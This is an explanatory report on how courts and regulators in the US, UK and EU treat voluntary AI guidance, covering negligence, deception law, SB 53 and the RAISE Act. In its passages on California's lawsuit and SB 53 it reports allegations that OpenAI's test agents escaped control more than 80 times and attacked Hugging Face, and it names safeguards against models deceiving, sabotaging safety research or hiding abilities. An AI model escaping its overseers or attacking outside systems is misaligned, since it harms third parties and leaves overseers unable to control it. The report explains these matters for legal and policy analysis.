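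In Britain, a company that departs from a code is not liable for that reason alone. But a court must take a provision of the code into account if it is relevant to the question and was in force at the time the question concerns, though the court may still disagree with it. By contrast, an American judge applying *Skidmore* can give an unpersuasive bulletin no weight at all.

Suppose a homework app with a chatbot builds profiles of the children who use it. The children's code says profiling should be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason, and this app had it switched on in March. If a parent sued for breach of data protection law, the court would have to consider that provision, and the company could try to show that it had a compelling reason. If the Commissioner relaxed the code in June, the March version would still apply to what the app did in March. The Texas Act has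 no such rule about dates.

The Commissioner must also consult and go back to Parliament to amend a code, so a statutory code is harder to drop than a page on an agency's website. Most of the Commissioner's advice on AI is still ordinary guidance, but in 2025 the office announced that it would write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

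## Do courts rely on official guidance in AI cases?

A British court must consider a relevant provision of a statutory code, but no rule requires an American court to consider NIST's AI framework. One side has to offer it as evidence, usually through an expert witness, and the judge then decides whether the jury may hear about it. Lawyers have predicted since 2023 that using the framework this way would become common, but there is little sign of it yet. In the best-known chatbot lawsuits, the plaintiffs point to the companies' own rules and technology.

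### How a voluntary text becomes evidence

The usual starting point for negligence is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats. Judge Hand accepted that industry custom was relevant but wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A plaintiff can therefore win against a company that followed industry custom. A company can also depart from a respected text and still persuade a jury that it was careful.

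Official guidance can enter a case in the same way. In *Elledge* (2000), a South Carolina lawsuit over a child's injury on a school playground, the appeals court held that playground safety standards, including nonbinding federal guidelines, were admissible even though the school district had never formally adopted them. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not keep the NIST framework out of a trial just by showing that it had never agreed to follow it.

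A court can admit a text as evidence or treat it as a rule. Hurwitz and Lu describe a maritime lawsuit against an electric utility, *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), in which the judge did both. The judge treated the industry's safety code and the utility's internal standards as "mere evidence" of negligence. But the utility had also failed to meet a condition of a federal permit, and that failure contributed to a finding of negligence per se.

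Product liability depends on whether a product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective, rather than on how careful the company was. Voluntary standards matter most for design and warnings. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's highest court allowed evidence of industry custom, but only to show whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost. By contrast, in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court excluded evidence that a product complied with industry standards, because such evidence draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct. An AI developer might therefore be able to show its NIST records to a jury in one state but not in another.

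Standards also affect punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a forklift met the relevant private and federal standards, and the judge rejected the punitive damages claim before trial. But Fryc lists exceptions, including *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), where the company met industry standards but did not warn customers of a danger it knew remained. Similarly, a company that recorded a serious danger in a NIST risk file and then did nothing would get little protection from the file.

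Judges also exclude texts that don't apply to the case. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), the judge found federal workplace rules irrelevant in a lawsuit against a manufacturer because those rules govern employers. AI developers could make the same objection to guidance written for deployers.

Courts also disagree about how to treat standards published after a product was made. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an injured person's expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. If someone sued over an AI system released in 2022, the NIST framework of January 2023 would be weak evidence of what the developer should have known, but it might help show that a safer design was possible.

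Hurwitz and Lu's 107 cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often courts do any of this. According to the article, ChatGPT helped find patterns in the cases and draft the survey, which Hurwitz then revised. At least one footnote merges two unrelated cases into one citation, so a lawyer should look up each case before relying on it.

### Have courts used the NIST AI framework?

In a 2026 article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, Fryc reported that US courts already rely on NIST's framework and similar texts to decide how careful a company should have been, even where no statute requires it. Later in the article, he claimed only that courts can use them.

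Fryc's notes support only the weaker claim. He cites seven court cases, and only one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is about AI. He cites it to show that people are suing over chatbots as defective products, not for anything the judge did with NIST's framework. The other six cases, which concern a playground, a cruise ship, a scaffold, two vehicles and a tire, are good evidence that American courts consider industry standards, but they do not show what courts have done with NIST's framework.

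Five searches of the open web and one of a preprint archive found no court opinion that cites the framework for any purpose. Such an opinion may still exist, because the searches did not cover Westlaw, Lexis or court dockets, which contain many rulings that are hard to find elsewhere. Hurwitz and Lu concluded that courts had adopted few of the current AI frameworks. They used Westlaw, but the search terms they list, such as "industry standard" and the names of engineering bodies, could easily miss a reference to NIST. Searching Westlaw for the framework's name and recording how the judge used each citation would give a better count.

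Soon after NIST published the framework, the law firm Akin Gump predicted in *New AI Guidance* that it would "likely be used to assess reasonableness". Fryc makes the stronger claim that courts already use it this way.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes a more developed argument, based on *The T.J. Hooper*. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests having a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system whose risks are unacceptable, but many leading AI developers did not appear to have one. Under *Hooper*, a developer without a plan could be liable for the harm that followed, even if its competitors had no plan either.

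This is right about the competitors, but it goes too far on liability. Judge Hand held the tugboat owners liable because radios were available at small cost and would have warned them of that particular storm, not because a company must take every recommended precaution. A plaintiff would similarly have to show that a plan to halt the AI system was worth its cost and would have prevented the injury. Hurwitz and Lu also point out that courts respect custom largely because it reflects long experience, and there has been little time to gain experience with AI.

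In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the judge allowed Tesla to cite SAE J3016, an engineering association's voluntary classification of automated driving. Tesla wanted to show that its system was "level 2", which requires the driver to supervise at all times. The plaintiffs had asked the judge to exclude the standard as prejudicial. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. But the verdict does not show what jurors thought of J3016, which is a private standard that defines terms, not official guidance on how to make a car safe.

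A court may not need official guidance when a contract already assigns responsibility. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about software for preventing heart disease, the license left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

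### What the chatbot lawsuits plead

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), begins with general legal tests, alleging that the company failed to use "ordinary and reasonable care" with children and could have made the product much safer at little or no extra cost.

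The complaint also describes a more specific test, Google's own AI principles. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which reportedly refused to launch it because it did not meet the principles on safety and fairness. Garcia also alleges that Google's internal research had for years found the technology too dangerous to launch. If she is right, the defendants knew of the danger and had seen Google decline to take the risk.

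NIST does not appear in the complaint's summary of claims or in this history. Garcia does quote an official letter in which 54 attorneys general warned about AI's dangers to children. The letter helps her argue that the danger was foreseeable, but the passage she quotes does not specify how to build a safer chatbot. She also relies on binding laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors.

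In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead, treating Character.AI as a product rather than a service. According to the lawyer Lena Kempe's opinion piece *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the judge also allowed claims against Google, partly because it had supplied essential computing infrastructure. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide how careful the companies should have been. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had settled on undisclosed terms, so the case is unlikely to produce a decision on the standard of care.

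Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide. They bring seven claims, including negligence and product liability. They allege that OpenAI could have detected and stopped Adam's dangerous conversations with ChatGPT, directed him to help or flagged his messages for human review. According to their complaint, OpenAI already used this kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*; Tyson & Mendes, *Raine v. OpenAI*).

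This comparison can be more useful to a plaintiff than official guidance because it suggests that the precaution existed and that the company knew how to use it and could afford it. OpenAI could answer that recognizing a request for song lyrics is much easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger. Both sides would then argue about what OpenAI's technology could do, which experts can test, rather than how to interpret a broad subcategory of the NIST framework.

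Companies' written policies can play a similar role. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects plaintiffs to cite internal AI policies as evidence of the standard of care, and defendants to answer that no settled industry standard existed at the time. But a policy does not automatically create a legal duty. In the *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017), which concerned purely financial losses, the judge rejected the theory that a company owed a duty because it had undertaken to follow an industry policy. (A company that misleads customers about the guidance it follows faces a separate claim for deception.)

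Official guidance could also matter in a case because a company chose to adopt it as internal policy. If the policy required engineers to carry out the framework's Measure 2.6 before each release, a plaintiff could ask for the results.

### The precedent from data breaches

NIST's cybersecurity framework has been available since 2014, so it is a better guide than the newer AI framework to how courts treat voluntary NIST guidance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), it is the "go-to framework" when US courts consider whether a company's cybersecurity was reasonable, while ISO 27001, the main international standard, seldom comes up. The paper predicts that courts will likewise prefer NIST's AI framework to ISO's AI standard, ISO 42001, and that a certificate of compliance will "almost never be dispositive".

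Even a "go-to" framework may affect the outcome of few cases. People who sue after a data breach often allege that the company fell short of the NIST framework, and some list individual subcategories, which helps them describe what was missing. But an early ruling in their favor usually means only that their allegations, if true, would support a claim. Many of these lawsuits then settle, and others fail because the plaintiffs cannot show a real injury, so judges seldom decide whether the security was good enough. Counting complaints that mention the framework would greatly overstate its effect on judgments.

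Two appeals court decisions on data security show how judges can use more specific guidance. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had repeatedly broken into a hotel company's systems, and the company argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The court disagreed, partly because a 2007 Federal Trade Commission guide for businesses had advised against many of the practices at issue. The guide did not make any practice mandatory, but Wyndham could have learned from it that its security might be inadequate.

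In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves had stolen $440,000 from a business's bank account. The court had to decide whether the bank's security procedures were "commercially reasonable", a legal principle. To assess them, it used 2005 guidance from federal bank regulators that treated a password alone as inadequate for high-risk transactions. The court ruled for the bank, which used more than passwords and had also offered to require a second employee's approval for each payment, an option the customer had refused.

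In both cases the guidance supported the decision but did not determine it alone. Judges could use the guidance because it was specific enough to compare with what the company had done. For example, anyone can check whether a bank relied only on passwords. Some parts of the NIST AI framework allow a similar comparison, such as Manage 2.4 on who can shut a system down, but many do not.

### An invented case in which both sides cite NIST

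Suppose a developer sells clinics a chatbot that advises patients whether to seek emergency care. In 2025 the developer tests the chatbot on the records of 2,000 patients who had needed emergency care, and it advises waiting in 40 cases (2 percent). The developer has set its risk tolerance at 3 percent, so it records the result and releases the product. A man with chest pain then follows the chatbot's advice to wait and suffers permanent heart damage. He sues the developer for negligence.

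Both sides' experts rely on Measure 2.6, under which the organization evaluates the system for safety, keeps the remaining risk within its own tolerance and shows that the system can "fail safely". The developer's expert testifies that the company tested the chatbot, documented the test and stayed within its risk tolerance. The patient's expert replies that the company set that tolerance itself, and that a chatbot designed to fail safely would have passed an unclear case of chest pain to a nurse.

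The framework came out two years before the test, so the developer can't credibly claim that nobody in 2025 expected safety testing or a safe way to fail. It also gives the patient's lawyers a list of records to request. If the developer had done no safety test at all, the framework would be useful evidence of carelessness.

The experts would still have to explain how Measure 2.6 applies to this chatbot, not just quote it. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), the judge excluded an expert who had listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them.

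The framework cannot settle whether 2 percent is too many missed emergencies, or whether the developer should have arranged for a nurse. For that, a court can use the Hand formula, which comes from a later opinion by the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

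Suppose 10,000 chats a month mention chest pain and 200 of them are real emergencies. If the chatbot misses 2 percent of the emergencies, it misses four. If one of those four patients suffers lasting harm valued at $400,000, the expected loss is $400,000 a month. A nurse could review all 10,000 chats for $6 each, or $60,000 a month. If the reviews prevented three-quarters of the harm, they would avoid $300,000 in expected losses, so failing to have them looks negligent.

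Now suppose the patient's expert argues that a nurse should also review the other 90,000 chats the system handles each month. This would cost another $540,000. If it prevented only $50,000 of harm, the developer could reasonably decline. Both calculations use the same framework, but the answer depends on which precaution the patient proposes.

NIST supplies none of these costs or probabilities, so the parties would have to get them from medical experts, wage data and the developer's records. Measure 2.6 did lead the developer to measure and record the 2 percent, which the patient is now using against the developer. If the developer hadn't run the test, the patient would have found the calculation harder but could have argued much more simply that the developer was careless. The judge would probably instruct the jury on reasonable care rather than give it a formula, and the jury might weigh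 the same facts more loosely.

The developer could also argue that the clinic should have provided the nurse. NIST wrote the framework for organizations that build AI and those that use it, so both sides could quote it here too. The contract between the developer and the clinic might help the court more.

If NIST recommended nurse review in a health care profile published in 2027, the patient could try to use the profile to show that such a review was feasible, as the plaintiff in *Sappington* used the later standard. The profile would be weak evidence that the developer should have known in 2025 to provide one.

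### Courts in the European Union

National courts in the EU must consider European Commission recommendations, even though these are not binding. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium relied on recommendations about occupational diseases when he sought compensation. The European Court of Justice held that the recommendations did not give him enforceable rights, but that national judges had to consider them, particularly where they helped to interpret national laws that implemented them or where they supplemented binding EU law. After considering a recommendation, a judge can still decide not to follow it.

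It is less clear that *Grimaldi* covers the general-purpose AI code. Independent experts wrote the code and the Commission then approved it as adequate, so it is not formally a Commission recommendation. A lawyer could argue that the same duty should apply, since the code supplements binding duties in the AI Act. The other side could point out that the code's drafters did not treat compliance with it as conclusive.

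Disputes over the code may reach the EU's own courts first, because a model provider can challenge a fine there. Someone injured by an AI system would more often sue in a national court under that country's liability rules. The EU dropped its proposed directive on AI liability (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026), so those rules still differ between countries.

### The UK statement on AI and negligence

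In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how existing English law governs liability for harm caused by AI. The taskforce is industry-led, includes senior judges, and belongs to an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice. Its statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive.

Courts have already widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), for example, a High Court judge adopted the taskforce's reasoning when he treated bitcoin as property. Whittaker was in the expert group for the AI statement, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but the earlier citations are on public record.

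The taskforce concluded that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI. It considers careless users and developers of products with a narrow purpose likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model would usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. On this view, the company behind the hypothetical medical chatbot would be more likely to be liable than the company that supplies its language model.

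Official and professional guidance matters most in the taskforce's discussion of doctors, lawyers and other professionals. A professional must show the skill and care of a competent member of the profession, and courts use expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies to decide what that standard requires. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) also gives regulatory standards an important role, and lists several British bodies, including the regulators of solicitors and barristers, that have addressed professionals' duties when using AI. Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors to influence how courts judge surveyors who use AI. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says professionals must still use their own judgment.

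English law gives accepted practice even more weight in medicine. Under the *Bolam* test, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. The test still applies to clinicians who use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). American malpractice law also defers to professional practice, but Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI developers will get similar treatment, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that can discipline its members. Courts may therefore give more weight to guidance for radiologists on using AI than to guidance for the engineers who built it.

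Professionals can also be negligent for *not* using AI if a competent colleague would have. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist, an auditor and a solicitor, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). If a professional body recommended an AI tool for checking scans and a radiologist missed a tumor without using it, the patient could cite the recommendation against the radiologist. The radiologist could answer that few hospitals had the tool at the time, or that it was unreliable for that kind of scan.

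Product liability is less useful to people injured by AI in England. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but the taskforce thinks it unlikely that software alone counts as a product under the Act. A patient could sue the maker of a faulty surgical robot under the Act, but would probably have to prove negligence to win a claim against a chatbot's developer. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review this gap.

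## Can a company be held to its own claim that it follows guidance?

A company that falsely tells customers it follows the NIST framework breaks consumer protection law, which treats the claim as deception. The framework itself is voluntary, and a company can usually ignore it without breaking the law.

Suppose the hiring-software company writes on its website that it tests every release for bias, as NIST recommends in Measure 2.11, and an employer buys the software partly for that reason. If the company then releases a version without testing it, the statement becomes false and a regulator can sue. The regulator has to prove that the statement was misleading and mattered to buyers, but not that the law required a test or that the software was biased.

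The regulator's chances depend heavily on what the company wrote:

| Claim on the website | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "We take fairness seriously" | Almost nothing, because courts usually treat such statements as sales talk |
| "We use the NIST framework" | Using none of it, since NIST lets organizations choose among the subcategories |
| "We test every release for bias" | One release without a test |
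| "We hold back any release with a gap above 5 points" | One release with a gap of 8 points |

Deception law mainly protects the people who relied on the company's claim, in this case employers. A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected probably never saw the website, so she would have to sue on other grounds, such as discrimination.

### The FTC's power over deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

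The FTC has used this power in dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to participate in Privacy Shield or its predecessor, both voluntary programs for transferring personal data from Europe. Many of these companies had let their certification lapse but left the claim on their websites. The cases were easy to prove because the US Commerce Department kept a list of participants. NIST keeps no list of organizations that follow its AI framework, so the FTC would have to examine a company's records to show that its claim was false.

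A looser claim can also lead to a lawsuit. In the *Wyndham* case, the FTC accused the hotel company of unfairness, and also of deception because its privacy policy had promised "industry standard practices" for protecting customer data. The appeals court ruled only on unfairness, and the parties later settled. In 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender or racial bias without evidence for the claim.

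The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order barring the company from repeating the conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The main risk for a company that exaggerates its use of the NIST framework may therefore be years of supervision rather than an immediate fine.

### What the FTC wants from Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public on September 30, when Walker's (2026) *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* linked it to scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed.

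On October 14 the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. It covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC would need both kinds of document for a deception case, because it would have to compare what a company told the public with what its engineers did. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

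The FTC has confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further. Subpoenas gather evidence and do not mean the agency has found that a company broke the law. The FTC has not publicly identified any statement it considers false, so it is unclear whether claims about official guidance are part of the investigation. It could also bring a case for unfairness, which does not require a misleading statement, or close the investigation without suing anyone.

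### Florida and California sue over OpenAI's own words

States have their own deception laws and have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a section on marketing lists the public statements behind the claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as trustworthy, reliable and safe. They include:

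- a statement that safety is "core to our mission"
- social media posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers
- advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business
- posts that encourage people to use it to manage their health care
- a claim that its agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks
- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket"

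None of these is a claim to follow official guidance. Florida instead compares the advertising with evidence about the product, such as a study that found errors in about 45 percent of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The state also objects that the advertisements did not disclose ChatGPT can be wrong.

OpenAI could argue that the line about experts in your pocket is ordinary sales talk. The claim about data science is easier to test. The posts to parents probably matter most, because a parent might rely on them. Few parents would choose a chatbot because its developer followed NIST's framework, so a false claim about NIST might not be material to them. The same claim would matter much more to a hospital or bank that asked about the framework before signing a contract.

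In October a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. California sued on November 16 over how OpenAI tests its models. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already served the company with a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI centers on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Yet OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The company told his office that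 it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California still has to prove these allegations. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring.

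California is asking the court to order the two defendants to stop the conduct and to each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations by each defendant would come to $400,000. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for every misled user, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

The introduction to California's complaint, like Florida's list, relies on OpenAI's descriptions of its own work. The main lawsuits so far show that states will sue over AI safety claims, but they don't show that states will sue a company for falsely claiming to follow NIST guidance.

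### What SB 53 requires

California also has a law specifically about AI developers' safety promises. *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue is above $500 million.

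A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
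- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards
- reviewing the risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- responding to critical safety incidents
- governing its own compliance
- managing risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight

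The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 does not require a developer to follow the NIST framework or any other outside standard, so a developer could write that it had considered NIST's framework and preferred its own methods. But if it wrote that it would carry out Measure 2.6 before every release, it would have to do so. This duty goes further than ordinary deception law because the attorney general would not have to show that breaking the promise was likely to mislead a customer.

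The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, one maximum penalty would be 0.2 percent of that revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be at least 3 percent.

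Outsiders can read a framework but usually cannot see whether employees follow it. SB 53 therefore protects certain employees from retaliation if they report violations. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

California's SB 53 has a large gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Constantin (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation.

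The caption of Bonta's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Johnson mentions a claim under SB 53. California's older, broader laws may therefore be more useful against this kind of incident than SB 53, its frontier AI law.

### The first public allegation of a breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this category required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

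OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI said its tests and its experts' judgment had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

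The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the case reached court, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework beforehand, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and its reasons.

### How New York's RAISE Act differs

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has faced a penalty under it yet.

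| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | Describe how the developer "approaches" them | Describe how the developer "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Government office | Emergency services office receives reports | New office in the financial regulator oversees developers |

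Fryc considers the two laws similar in how they treat outside standards. The word "handles" might require a slightly more concrete description than "approaches", but a developer could still answer that it does not use a particular standard. The difference in oversight may matter more, because an office that regularly deals with developers has more chances to notice a vague or outdated answer.

New York and California both dropped stronger provisions from their AI laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California weakened its law somewhat after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

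### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Holding companies to their own commitments can give them a reason to make vaguer ones. Suppose one developer writes that it "will pause deployment" if a model completes half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and another writes that it "will consider appropriate measures" if a model shows concerning abilities. If both release a model that completes 60 percent of the attacks, only the first has clearly violated its framework. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to copy the second developer's wording next year.

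Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this incentive, though neither of the following examples proves that the law made a company promise less. In its GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI explained its framework in a way that reduced the number of models that would need the extra safeguards, although it says this was what it had always meant. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may fall outside SB 53's duty to comply, but a false statement about that promise could still be deceptive.

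Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of its agents' breakouts. That revision could make the rules stricter, so a change in wording after January 2026 does not necessarily mean weaker rules. A researcher could compare each company's framework before and after SB 53 took effect, count the commitments outsiders could check, and see whether words such as "will" had become "may". The law should make later changes easier to study, because companies have to publish their reasons for them.

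The main reply to the objection is that SB 53 limits how much a company can leave out. A framework with nothing about thresholds or outside assessors would violate the law, even if the company kept every promise in it. However, the law prescribes the subjects a framework must cover rather than the level of safety a company must reach. A developer can address outside assessors by writing that it uses them "where appropriate", a commitment that would be difficult to breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it.

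Other rules give companies less reason to be vague. Under the FTC's policy, a company cannot escape a deception claim just by choosing the more convenient of two reasonable readings of its statement. Companies that signed the EU code's safety chapter could write a looser framework for California, but the state attorney general's lawyers could ask why it differed from the one they gave the EU.

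## Do numerical thresholds change what developers do?

A developer that writes its own safety promises can make them vague. If a government sets a number instead, the developer cannot reword it, but it can change how it measures its product or decide that the number does not apply. The legal force of such numbers varies widely:

| Subject | Number | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (EU) | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Binding presumption, which the provider can contest |
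| General-purpose and modified models (EU) | 10^23 FLOP; one-third of the original compute | Non-binding guidelines |
| Hiring (US) | Selection-rate ratio of 0.8 | Rule of thumb in federal guidelines |
| Hiring audits (New York City) | The same kind of ratio, with no pass mark | Binding duty to publish it |
| Generative AI (China) | 90 percent acceptable answers, among others | Voluntary standard, tied to a mandatory filing |

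### Training compute in the EU

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has the extra duties for systemic risk unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports a narrow reading of the presumption, under which a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

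The Commission added two more numbers in non-binding guidelines in July 2025. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. These numbers are easy to mistake for law, as one developer on Hugging Face did with the first.

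Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

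The first two models in this table are invented. The other two use figures that their developers published.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^22 | Below both lines |
| Medium model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion used per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
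| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumption applies |

The medium model would cross the 10^25 threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Another company could train it on up to 5 trillion more tokens before reaching the one-third threshold. Most companies that adapt a model use far less data than that, so the provider duties don't apply to them.

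The small model is a harder case. Its developer could point out that it falls just short of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but a critic could cite a recital in the AI Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as showing significant generality.

### Have developers trained less because of the line?

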